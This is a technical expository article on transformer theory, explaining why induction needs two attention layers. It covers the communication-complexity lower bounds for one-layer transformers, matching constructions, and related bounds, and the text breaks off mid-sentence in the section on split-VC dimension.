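# Why induction needs two attention layers: lower bounds, constructions and associative memories

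## The induction task and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost every current large language model. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Some predictions depend on what the network learned in training, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Others depend on what appeared earlier in the same text. If a letter has mentioned a Dr Okonkwo once, the next "Dr" is probably followed by "Okonkwo" too, even if that name never appeared in the training data.

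Induction is a simple rule for predicting the next token: find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and predict the token that followed it. This takes only a few lines of code. In a transformer, it seems to require two layers of attention, the operation that moves information between positions. Over the past few years, researchers have proved why, and how large a single layer would have to be to do the same job.

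The question grew out of an effort to reverse-engineer small language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied the weights of attention-only models with at most two layers. The one-layer models were mostly tables of skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of some next token. For example, "keep" somewhere earlier and "in" as the current token make "mind" more likely. These tables are crude because a head (a single unit of attention) that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The two-layer models also contained heads that found earlier copies of the current token and repeated what had come next, even on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*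 (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that such heads might account for most of a language model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, though it described its evidence for large models as correlational.

These observations don't explain why a one-layer model fails to develop an induction head. There may be no setting of its weights that solves the problem, or training may have failed to find one. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a proof, and therefore a task with exactly defined inputs and outputs.

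### The task

The definition that the lower bounds use comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The input is a sequence of tokens $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$ from a finite alphabet, and the network must produce an output $\tau_i$ at every position $i$. To find the correct one, take the earlier positions that hold the same token as position $i$ and pick the rightmost:

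$$j_i = \max\{\,j : j < i \ \text{ and } \ \sigma_j = \sigma_i\,\}.$$

The correct output is the token right after position $j_i$, so $\tau_i = \sigma_{j_i+1}$. If the current token has not occurred before, the correct output is $\bot$, a special symbol outside the alphabet.

In the sequence A B C A, the first three tokens are all new, so the first three outputs are $\bot$. The fourth token is A, and the only earlier A, at position 1, is followed by B, so the fourth output is B.

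The word "rightmost" matters when a token has several earlier occurrences. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into transformer weights by hand, works through the string A C A B D A C D C A. Under the definition above, its outputs are $\bot$ $\bot$ C $\bot$ $\bot$ B A A D C. Position 9 holds a C, and earlier Cs occur at position 2, followed by A, and at position 7, followed by D. Position 7 is the rightmost of these, so the output at position 9 is D.

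Yang and colleagues output the current token instead of $\bot$ when there is no match. They also build a variant of the task that predicts the most frequent successor. In that variant, A and D tie at position 9, and they break the tie alphabetically, so the answer changes to A. All of these versions agree when the current token has exactly one earlier occurrence, which is the only case the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues needs.

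The literature often uses "induction head" for the induction task as well as for a type of attention head. Olsson and colleagues define the head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make the attended token more probable. Distinguishing the task from the head is useful because a network might solve the task without an induction head.

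### What a transformer computes

The network first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of $m$ numbers. Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so the network also uses a positional encoding, usually a second vector that it adds to the embedding. In the sequence A B C A, the vector at position 2 therefore starts out containing only the embedding of B plus the encoding of position 2.

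An attention head then moves information between positions. From the vector $X_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query, and from each vector $X_j$ it computes a key and a value. The inner product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives position $j$ a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Sanford and colleagues write this as

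$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, V(j, X_j), \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\langle Q(i,X_i),\, K(j,X_j)\rangle}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\langle Q(i,X_i),\, K(l,X_l)\rangle},$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the functions that produce queries, keys and values. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. With four positions and scores of 0, 5, 0 and 0, the second position gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, about 0.98, so the head's output is close to the value stored there. An averaging operation can therefore act as a lookup. Adding a million more positions with a score of 0 would reduce the second position's weight to about 0.00015. To keep the lookup sharp, the winning score has to grow with the length of the sequence, but only logarithmically.

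In practice, language models use matrices for $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Sanford and colleagues allow any functions of the position and the vector, which makes an impossibility result stronger because it also covers designs nobody has tried. Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The mask has no effect at the last position because no positions come after it.

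A layer usually runs several heads in parallel. Each head adds its output to the vector already at the position, and the next layer works on the sum. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers, where whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Standard transformers follow each attention layer with a feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It therefore cannot carry a token from one position to another, and much of the theory leaves it out, along with a rescaling step called layer normalization. A read-out turns the final vector into a predicted token, typically by scoring every token in the vocabulary and taking the one with the highest score.

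For a single attention layer with $h$ heads, the whole computation at position $i$ fits on one line:

$$\tau_i = \psi_{\text{out}}\big(i,\; X_i + Y_i^{(1)} + \cdots + Y_i^{(h)}\big),$$

with $\psi_{\text{out}}$ as the read-out. The line also explains the measure of size in the lower bound. Each of the $h$ heads brings $m$ numbers to position $i$, and if the network stores each number with $p$ bits of precision, the heads together bring at most $hmp$ bits. That product is what Sanford and colleagues mean by size. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of 147,456. This is not its parameter count, which is much larger (a single 768-by-768 matrix already has 589,824 entries). It measures how much the rest of the text can contribute, through attention, to the answer at one position.

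### Why first-layer keys hold the wrong token

Suppose a first-layer head is to do induction on the sequence A B C D A. At the last position, its query can encode "A". The head should put its weight on position 2, because the token before it is A and the value there is B, the answer. But the key at position 2 is $K(2, X_2)$, and $X_2$ contains only the embedding of B and the encoding of "2", so the key has no information about the A at position 1.

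Swapping the first and third tokens gives C B A D A, and the right answer becomes D, at position 4. The query at position 5 and the keys at positions 2 and 4 are unchanged, so their scores are the same and the head splits its weight between B and D in the same ratio as before. That ratio can favor the right answer in at most one of the two sequences.

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) state the condition in symbols in *Phase Space Attention*, a Qualcomm preprint mostly about a modified form of attention. A query at position $t$ should attend to a position $j$ where $\sigma_{j-1} = \sigma_t$, but a key computed from $\sigma_j$ alone is not enough to determine whether this holds. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make much the same point in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, writing that the B and the second A "initially have no shared information".

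This argument suggests that one layer will struggle with the task, but it doesn't prove that one layer cannot do it. When A and C trade places, the keys and values at positions 1 and 3 change, so the head's output can change too, and the read-out might use the difference. In the extreme case, the vector has a separate slot for every position and the head averages everything. The output then holds the entire sequence, and the read-out can work out the answer without help from attention. This requires a vector about as long as the text, and the lower bound rules out packing the necessary information into a short one.

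A second layer removes the obstacle, with one head in each layer. The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, can use the positional encodings to attend from each position to the one before it and copy that token into the residual stream. After it has run on A B C D A, position 2 holds B along with a record that an A came before it, and position 4 holds D along with a record of C. The second-layer head computes its keys from these fuller vectors. Its key at position 2 can now encode "an A came before", so the query for A matches it, and the value still supplies B. On the swapped sequence the records are swapped too, so the same head with the same weights attends to D.

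Elhage and colleagues call this shift the central trick of induction heads. Each token's key comes from the token before it, while its value comes from the token itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes the pair of heads as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model and the mechanism as more complex in larger ones.

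### Existence, size and training

"Can a transformer do induction?" runs together several questions that have different answers.

One question is whether suitable weights exist at all. A construction answers this by giving the matrices explicitly, so that they can be checked. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, gave one for two layers with a single head in each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a two-layer construction for a related statistical task, in which the sequences come from Markov chains of any order (random sequences where each token depends on a fixed number of tokens before it). But Yang and colleagues allow the number of parameters and their values to depend on the maximum length of the input, as long as the dependence is stated. Under that definition, a single layer can also do the task, using the trick with one slot per position, so the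 existence of suitable weights does not distinguish one layer from two.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer needs $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so the product of its number of heads $h$, embedding dimension $m$ and bits of precision $p$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. If the alphabet has no more than $n$ tokens, two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, which is at most a constant times the logarithm of $n$. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Doubling the input length doubles the one-layer lower bound, but the two-layer network needs only a constant number of extra bits per number.

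Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error, can fail to find weights that solve the task, even when they exist. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic text made from character statistics. Two-layer models predicted the repeated pairs with over 99 percent accuracy when the tokens to match stayed fixed across sequences, and 95 percent when they varied, while one-layer models reached around 55 percent. This gap is consistent with the theorem but could not prove a limit on one-layer models, because training may have missed weights that perform better.

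Good weights can also exist but take a long time to reach by training. Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer model in which three parameters describe the induction head at any context length. When they trained only those three, the time until the head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so a context ten times as long takes roughly a hundred times as much training.

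## The proof that one attention layer must grow with the input

The argument about first-layer keys does not exclude a read-out that recovers the answer from a head's output. To rule this out, Sanford and colleagues count how much information about the text can reach the last position, regardless of where the head attends.

### What the theorem covers

Any single attention layer that solves the induction task on every sequence of length $n$ over an alphabet of just three symbols must satisfy $hmp = \Omega(n)$. That is, $hmp \ge cn$ for all large enough $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant, the same for all such layers.

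The theorem places almost no restrictions on the layer's parts. The embedding, queries, keys, values and read-out can come from any functions. These functions don't have to be linear, continuous or findable by training, and they can be different for every $n$. Adding a feed-forward layer after the attention doesn't help, because the read-out can already include it. The model fixes only how information moves between positions, which is through $h$ weighted averages of $m$-dimensional vectors.

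It also limits precision to $p$ bits, which means that one can round the outputs of the embedding functions and of the heads to $p$ bits without changing any of the layer's answers. The theorem would be false without a limit on precision, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and could store the whole text.

### The INDEX problem

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. In the INDEX problem, Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, and Bob holds a position $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing $i^*$, and Bob must name the bit $f_{i^*}$.

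Alice can always send all $k$ bits, but fewer aren't enough for Bob to always answer correctly. Suppose $k = 4$ and she sends only 3 bits. There are 16 possible strings but only 8 possible messages, so at least two strings must lead to the same message. Say they are 1011 and 1001, which differ in the third bit. If Bob holds position 3, he sees the same message in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The same pigeonhole argument works for every $k$, however Alice encodes her string and however much computing power she has, because fewer than $k$ bits always give fewer than $2^k$ messages.

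The problem is hard only because Bob cannot send Alice a message. If he could, he would send his position and she would reply with a single bit. For a string of a million bits, that would take 21 bits in total instead of a million.

### Turning INDEX into induction

Sanford and colleagues have Alice and Bob jointly write an input for the transformer. It has $n = 2k+1$ tokens from the alphabet $\{0, 1, ?\}$:

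$$\sigma = (e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?).$$

Alice puts her bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions, setting $e_i =\ ?$ for $i = i^*$ and $e_i = 0$ otherwise. The last token is always a question mark.

Let $k = 4$, let Alice hold $f = (1, 0, 1, 1)$ and let Bob hold position 3. Bob's tokens are then 0, 0, ?, 0, and the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
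|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The current token, at position 9, is a question mark. The only earlier question mark is at position 5, and the token after it is 1, so the correct output is 1. This is Alice's third bit, the one Bob wants. If Bob had wanted her second bit, the sequence would have been 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?, and the correct output would have been 0. Alice's four tokens are the same in both sequences.

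So if a single layer solves the induction task, Bob can solve INDEX by computing that layer's output at position 9. He knows all of the layer's functions and his own tokens, but not Alice's tokens. The proof therefore depends on how many bits she must send for him to compute the output.

### What Alice has to send

Consider one head, and write $w_j$ for the exponential of the score that the last position gives to position $j$. Write $V_j$ for the value there. The head's output at position 9 is the sum of all the $w_j V_j$ divided by the sum of all the $w_j$. Both sums split by owner:

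$$Y_9 = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

$$A = w_2V_2 + w_4V_4 + w_6V_6 + w_8V_8, \qquad Z_A = w_2 + w_4 + w_6 + w_8.$$

$B$ and $Z_B$ are the corresponding sums over positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ by herself, because the query comes from the final question mark, which she knows, and the keys and values at the even positions come from her own tokens. Bob can compute $B$ and $Z_B$.

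To combine the two halves, Bob needs only the weighted average of Alice's values and their total weight, not her individual tokens. Suppose that, in one coordinate of the vector, Alice's values average 0.5 with a total weight of 6, and Bob's average 2 with a total weight of 4. The head's output in that coordinate is then $(6 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 2)/10 = 1.1$. Alice would send just as many numbers if she held four million tokens instead of four.

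For each head, she sends her weighted average $r = A/Z_A$, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight, $s = \log Z_A$, which is one number. She sends the logarithm because the weights are exponentials, and their total can be so large or so small that writing it out would take far too many bits. The average doesn't need a logarithm because it can never exceed the largest value that goes into it.

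Each of these $m + 1$ numbers takes a constant multiple of $p$ bits, so one head costs at most $Cmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and all the heads together cost at most $Chmp$. With that message Bob computes every head's output, adds the outputs to the vector already at position 9, applies the read-out and gets the bit he wanted. This is a valid protocol for INDEX, so Alice's message must have at least $k$ bits:

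$$Chmp \ge k, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

### Rounding

One gap remains. Alice cannot send exact real numbers, so she sends rounded versions $\hat r$ and $\hat s$, each within $\varepsilon = 2^{-3p}$ of the true value, and Bob computes

$$\frac{\hat r e^{\hat s} + B}{e^{\hat s} + Z_B}$$

instead of the true output. Sanford and colleagues show that, in every coordinate, the result is off by at most $2^{-p}$.

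The rounding of $r$ does the least damage. Alice's average enters the output multiplied by her share of the total weight, which is below 1, so this error adds at most $\varepsilon$. The rounding of $s$ changes the share itself. As a function of $s$, the share $e^s/(e^s + Z_B)$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so it moves by at most $\varepsilon/4$. It multiplies an average of size at most $2^p$, which gives an error of at most $2^p\varepsilon/4$. Bob's part of the output has the same denominator, and there the error in $s$ costs at most another $1.25 \cdot 2^p \varepsilon$. Altogether that makes

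$$\left(1.5 \cdot 2^p + 1\right) 2^{-3p} \le 2^{-p}.$$

With 16-bit numbers, the left side is about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ and the right side about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Alice keeps three times as many bits as the layer uses because the values, which can be as large as $2^p$, magnify her errors.

The proof assumes that an error of $2^{-p}$ in a head's output is harmless. Rounding alone doesn't quite guarantee this, because a tiny error can move a number across a nearby rounding boundary. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) avoid the issue by assuming that the layer rounds every weight and every weighted value to a $p$-bit fixed-point number before adding them up, and that $p$ is at least the base-2 logarithm of the input length. Alice can then send her partial sums exactly, in $O(p)$ bits per number, and Bob gets the layer's exact output. The conclusion has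 the same form under either assumption.

### The step that needs a single layer

The split into Alice's sums and Bob's sums is the only step of the proof that depends on the number of layers. It works because each term $w_j V_j$ depends only on the token at position $j$ and the final question mark, which both of them know, so whichever of them holds that token can compute the term alone.

In a second layer, Alice can no longer compute her keys from her own tokens alone. Suppose the first layer has a previous-token head. The vector at position 6 then holds Alice's 1 together with a record of Bob's token at position 5. To compute the second-layer key at position 6, Alice would have to know whether Bob put a question mark at position 5, that is, whether his index is 3. The second-layer head needs this same information to find the match. Bob would have to send it to Alice, and the proof then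 fails because INDEX takes only a handful of bits once Bob can send messages.

The argument hardly depends on the exponential in the softmax. It needs the numerator and the denominator to be sums over positions, and it would also work with other weights. Ma and Sojoudi prove their bound for any function that turns scores into weights, with or without normalization.

In another task, the input lists the $M$ edges of a directed graph and then names one node, which has exactly one outgoing edge. The layer must output the node at the other end of that edge. This is a basic step of depth-first search, which explores a graph by following edges until it has to turn back. The proof encodes INDEX by arranging Alice's bits in a square grid and turning each bit into an edge. The edge's source stands for the bit's row, and its target stands for the bit's column and value. Bob then replaces the source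 of the edge for the bit he wants with the query node $q$.

If Alice's string is 1011, the four edges run from row 1 to "column 1, bit 1" and "column 2, bit 0", and from row 2 to "column 1, bit 1" and "column 2, bit 1". If Bob's index is 3, the third edge now starts at $q$, and Bob can read the bit, 1, from the only node that $q$ leads to. Heads times dimension times precision must be $\Omega(M)$. A dense graph on $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^2$ edges, so a single layer needs a size of order $N^2$ for such a graph.

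Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that a second layer reduces the number of parameters or the running time. Their two-layer network is much smaller in this sense, but its matrices still have on the order of $N^2$ entries.

The method also works on tasks that are less like a lookup. Yang and colleagues point to a similar communication argument that small single layers cannot recognize correctly nested brackets. But the method does not extend easily to deeper networks. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) describe the one-layer bounds as unconditional, meaning that they do not depend on an unproven conjecture. They note that all earlier limits for multi-layer transformers did depend on one. To remove the conjecture, they had to devise a new communication model in which several players exchange messages once per layer.

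### The earlier bound for function composition

Six months before the induction result, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, applied the same kind of argument to a task with two lookups. The prompt contains facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and the model must name the profession of John's mother. Formally, the prompt describes two functions $g$ and $f$, each on a domain of $n$ items, and the task is to find $f(g(x))$.

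The game has three players. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and all three know $x$. Xavier has to name $f(g(x))$. Faye and Grace may each send him a message, but they may not talk to each other. Grace's messages don't count toward the communication total, so she can tell Xavier $g(x)$. Faye is in Alice's position, because she holds a table of $n$ entries and doesn't know which one Xavier needs. There are $n^n$ possible tables, so by the pigeonhole argument she must send $n \log n$ bits (with logarithms to base 2).

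A transformer layer again gives a protocol that needs less communication. For each of the layer's $H$ heads, Faye sends $d$ numbers for her part of the numerator and one for her part of the denominator, so her message is $H(d+1)p$ bits long. If this is less than $n \log n$, the layer cannot solve the task.

Some of the differences from the induction theorem are cosmetic. Peng and colleagues use ordinary matrices for queries, keys and values, but the splitting step doesn't depend on that. Their bound has no hidden constant because they assume that $p$ bits are enough for each partial sum, a point that Sanford and colleagues address in an appendix. The extra factor of $\log n$ comes from the larger alphabet, since each of Faye's entries takes $\log n$ bits and each of Alice's takes one.

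A more substantial difference is that Peng and colleagues also bound how often the layer fails. The induction theorem guarantees only that a layer below the bound gets at least one input wrong. For composition, let $R = n\log n - H(d+1)p$ be the shortfall in bits. Then the layer answers wrongly with probability at least $R/(3n\log n)$ over random functions and queries. For example, if $n = 1024$, then $n\log n = 10{,}240$. A layer with 4 heads, dimension 79 and 16-bit precision has $H(d+1)p = 5{,}120$, half that amount, so it answers wrongly with probability at least $1/6$.

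This is because a message of limited length can carry only limited information about the table, and that information has to cover all the entries. The same reasoning applies to INDEX. If Alice sends half as many bits as she holds, Bob learns on average at most half a bit about the entry he wants, so he must be wrong at least 11 percent of the time when her string and his position are random. A single layer far below the induction bound therefore fails on more than a few unusual inputs.

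Does the composition result already cover induction? Peng and colleagues remark that their proof barely uses $g$ and really rules out looking up a single function. Their example is a prompt that lists the birthplaces of famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?" But the argument relies heavily on their added condition that the answer must appear at the last token. That token is a question mark, and a first-layer query computed from it contains no information about Einstein, so the person holding the list of birthplaces doesn't know which entry to send.

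In the induction task, Alice knows which token to look up, because it is the current token, but she doesn't know where its earlier copy is. The proof needs the INDEX construction to show that hiding this location makes the task as hard as hiding the token itself.

### A bound that adds heads and dimension

In an appendix to *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) prove another one-layer bound, for a statistical task related to induction. The layer must estimate a conditional $k$-gram, the distribution of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens. They state the theorem for the "conditional 3-gram", but the formula in the proof matches only the last two tokens, so by this definition the theorem concerns a 2-gram.

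They start from a different communication problem, called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold $m$ bits and must find out whether there is any place where both have a 1. Even when they can talk back and forth, any deterministic method takes at least $m$ bits. The corresponding input is

$$2, a_1, b_1, 2, a_2, b_2, \ldots, 2, a_m, b_m, 2, 1.$$

With $a = (1,0,1)$ and $b = (0,1,1)$, this gives 2 1 0 2 0 1 2 1 1 2 1. The last two tokens, 2 1, appear together twice earlier, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the correct estimate for the token 1 is one half. In general, the estimate is the fraction of Alice's 1s that are in the same position as one of Bob's 1s. (The paper mistakenly puts Bob's 1s in the denominator, but this does not affect the argument.) If the estimate is above zero, the two strings overlap.

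Because both may speak, they can save on the message. Alice first sends the logarithm of her total weight for each head, which costs $pH$ bits. Bob adds his own and sends back the full totals, for another $pH$. Alice now knows the final denominators, so she can finish her part of every head and merge all the heads into one $d$-dimensional vector before sending it, at a cost of $dp$ bits. Bob completes the computation and reports the result in one bit. For inputs of length $T$, the strings have $m = T/3 - 1$ bits, and so

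$$2pH + dp + 1 \ge \frac{T}{3} - 1.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues allow layer normalization and feed-forward layers, and they require the estimate to be accurate only to within $1/(3T)$. Like Peng and colleagues, they assume that $p$ bits suffice for each number that Alice and Bob exchange.

Their bound can be much more demanding than the induction theorem because it constrains a sum of heads and dimension rather than a product. With a million tokens, 20-bit precision, 1,000 heads and 1,000 dimensions, the product $hmp$ is 20 million, 20 times the input length. But $2pH + dp$ is only 60,000, far below the about 333,331 bits that disjointness requires, so such a layer cannot compute the 2-gram.

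The same argument does not prove the stronger bound for plain induction. The saving depends on Bob's reply, and INDEX is easy once Bob can reply. Set disjointness stays hard when both parties can send messages, but encoding it requires matching two tokens, one that marks the position and one that carries Alice's bit.

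## How tight the one-layer bound is and what it leaves possible

The bound $hmp = \Omega(n)$ rules out small single layers but does not show what size is sufficient. Sanford and colleagues prove only the lower bound, but a matching construction for the inputs in their proof is easy to derive and check by hand.

### One head for every pair

Each of those inputs consists of $k = (n-1)/2$ pairs $(e_j, f_j)$ followed by a question mark. Bob's token $e_j$ is also a question mark in exactly one pair, and the answer is Alice's bit $f_j$ from that pair.

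Give the layer $k$ heads, one for each pair, and let $B = 3 \ln n$. At the last position, head $j$ uses these scores:

- $3B$ for the position of $e_j$ if it holds a 0, and 0 if it holds a question mark
- $2B$ for the position of $f_j$
- 0 for every other position

The value at $f_j$ is $+1$ if the bit is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0. All other values are 0. The layer adds the heads' outputs, and the read-out returns 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

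Suppose $e_j$ is the question mark. Then $f_j$ has a weight of $e^{2B} = n^6$ before normalization, and each of the other $n-1$ positions has a weight of 1. The head's output is therefore within $n^{-5}$ of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the bit. If $e_j$ is 0, its weight is $e^{3B} = n^9$, which is $n^3$ times the weight of $f_j$, and the output is within $n^{-3}$ of 0. Together, the heads of this second kind contribute less than $n^{-2}$, so the sum always has the right sign.

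In the earlier example, Alice held 1011, Bob held position 3 and $n$ was 9. Head 3 outputs about 0.99998, heads 1 and 4 each output about 0.0014, and head 2 outputs about $-0.0014$. The sum is about 1.001, so the answer is 1, which is correct.

First-layer keys were a problem because the key at $f_j$ has no information about $e_j$. These heads don't need that information in the key, because a 0 at $e_j$ draws attention weight away from $f_j$.

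Each head needs only one dimension, and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision are more than enough. The total size is $O(n \log n)$, so on these inputs the bound is tight up to at most a logarithmic factor. But the heads don't work on sequences of any other shape.

### Gathering the whole text

The earlier construction with one slot per position is cruder, but it solves the full induction task at every position. Its single head has $n$ dimensions, and averaging divides each token's code by $n$. The result takes $O(\log n)$ bits to store, so this layer also has size $O(n \log n)$.

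The slots can even share a single number. The symbols 0, 1 and ? are written as the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the value at position $j$ is the digit times $4^{-j}$. Multiplying the average of the values by $n$ then gives a number whose base-4 digits are the text. For example, the sequence 0 1 ? becomes 0.012 in base 4. This takes one head, one dimension and roughly $2n$ bits, so the size is proportional to $n$. The bound of Sanford and colleagues is therefore tight up to a constant factor in their model.

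| Method | Heads | Dimension | Bits of precision | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per pair (proof's inputs only) | $(n-1)/2$ | 1 | $O(\log n)$ | sign of a sum |
| One slot per position | 1 | $n$ | $O(\log n)$ | searches the text |
| One long number | 1 | 1 | about $2n$ | extracts digits, then searches |

In the last two rows, the read-out, not attention, does all the matching, and the theorem does not limit the read-out's size. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that this method works for any function, because a softmax layer with unlimited precision can encode its whole input and a large enough network after it can compute the function from that encoding. A bound that allows unlimited precision must therefore limit the size of the read-out.

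### Linear in the length of the text

Sanford and colleagues write that one layer must be exponentially larger than two layers need to be. The two-layer network's size is about $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the text, and $n$ is exponential in $\log n$, so a layer whose size is proportional to $n$ is already exponentially larger. They do not claim that the layer must grow exponentially with $n$.

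For a text of 1,000 tokens, two layers need a size of some constant times 10, and one layer needs some constant times 1,000. The constructions in the table show that one layer does not need a size exponential in the length. Such a size would be on the order of $2^{1000}$ for this text, which is far too large to build.

Yang and colleagues state that a single layer fails at induction if its size is $o(N)$, meaning that it grows more slowly than the length $N$. *Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026), which proposes a modified attention layer, also overstates the result, by leaving out size. It says that standard transformers need at least two layers for induction because an attention score cannot access the token before the key. The score does have this limit, but a large layer can get the answer without accessing that token in the score.

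### A layer of realistic size

A small language model could plausibly have a layer with 12 heads, each with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, and a context of 1,024 tokens. For these illustrative sizes, the product is $12 \times 64 \times 16 = 12{,}288$. (The earlier figure of 147,456 counted all 768 embedding dimensions for every head, but those dimensions are usually divided among the heads.) A text of 1,023 tokens in the form that the proof uses contains only 511 of Alice's bits, so the theorem alone does not rule out induction in this layer.

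The bound does rule out the layer at greater lengths. The rounding step of the proof gives a rough size for Alice's message. For each head, she sends about 65 bits for each of the 64 averages and fewer than 90 for the logarithm of her total weight, for a total of about 51,000 bits across 12 heads. With three symbols, the contradiction therefore begins at about 102,000 tokens. But language models have much larger vocabularies. If $f_j$ can be almost any of 50,000 tokens, it carries about 15.6 bits instead of one, and a text of about 6,500 tokens is already too long for the layer.

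These figures overstate what a real layer can do, because the theorem ignores most of the restrictions on real models. A real layer applies the same matrices at every position, and a language model must handle inputs of all lengths with one set of weights. An attention-only model also has a linear read-out, which computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the final vector's entries.

A linear read-out is enough to change the answer at 1,024 tokens. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) study attention-only layers of this kind and ask how many heads a task needs when dimension and precision are unlimited. They show that such a layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits with $2^n$ heads, and that almost all of these functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. Their theorem about induction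 concerns chains of lookups, and for a single lookup it gives only the trivial minimum of one head. The counting method behind their $2^n/n^2$ bound gives a much higher minimum for that case.

With a linear read-out, the choice between 0 and 1 depends on the sign of a constant plus $H$ fractions, one for each head. Alice's tokens affect each fraction through only two real numbers, her part of the numerator and her part of the denominator. The denominators are positive, so multiplying through by them preserves the sign and gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$ in Alice's $2H$ numbers for each of Bob's $k$ possible positions. The signs of these $k$ polynomials must give the bits of her string.

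She has $2^k$ possible strings, so the polynomials must be able to produce $2^k$ different sign patterns. A theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 limits how many they can produce. In its usual form, $k$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $v$ variables have at most $(4eDk/v)^v$ patterns of nonzero signs, as long as $k \ge v$. With $D = H$ and $v = 2H$, this gives

$$2^k \le (2ek)^{2H}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad H \ge \frac{k}{2\log_2(2ek)}.$$

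For $k = 511$, the right side is about 22.3, so an attention-only layer needs at least 23 heads to do induction on every text of 1,023 tokens, however wide and precise its heads are. The construction with one head per pair uses 511 heads and a linear read-out, so the minimum number of heads for the proof's inputs is between 23 and 511. In general, this minimum is between the order of $n/\log n$ and $n/2$.

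The three factors of $hmp$ (heads, dimension and precision) are nearly interchangeable when the read-out is unrestricted, as the table shows. With a linear read-out, extra dimensions and bits cannot make up for missing heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye prove that a layer with $H$ heads and a yes-or-no output gains nothing from more than $2H + 1$ embedding dimensions. The minimum of 23 heads does not apply to models with a feed-forward layer after the attention, because that layer makes the read-out nonlinear.

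### Unlimited precision

For read-outs that include a feed-forward network, a different technique removes the limit on precision. Kozachinskiy introduced it for single-head layers, and *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any number of heads. The technique uses VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

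To apply this to a single function, Kozachinskiy and colleagues divide its arguments into two groups. One group stays as the input and the other becomes parameters, so each setting of the parameters gives a function of the input. The split-VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that any such division produces.

Their example is the function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \oplus (x_3 \wedge x_4)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". Let $x_1$ and $x_3$ be the input, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ the parameters. The function equals $x_2$ on the input $x_1 = 1, x_3 = 0$, and $x_4$ on the input $x_1 = 0, x_3 = 1$. The parameters can therefore give these two inputs any labels, so the split-VC dimension is at least 2, and it is in fact exactly 2.

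Now suppose that a single layer computes a function $f$ at a blank token appended to the text. Let $d$ be its dimension, $H$ its number of heads and $P$ the number of parameters in its output network. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that

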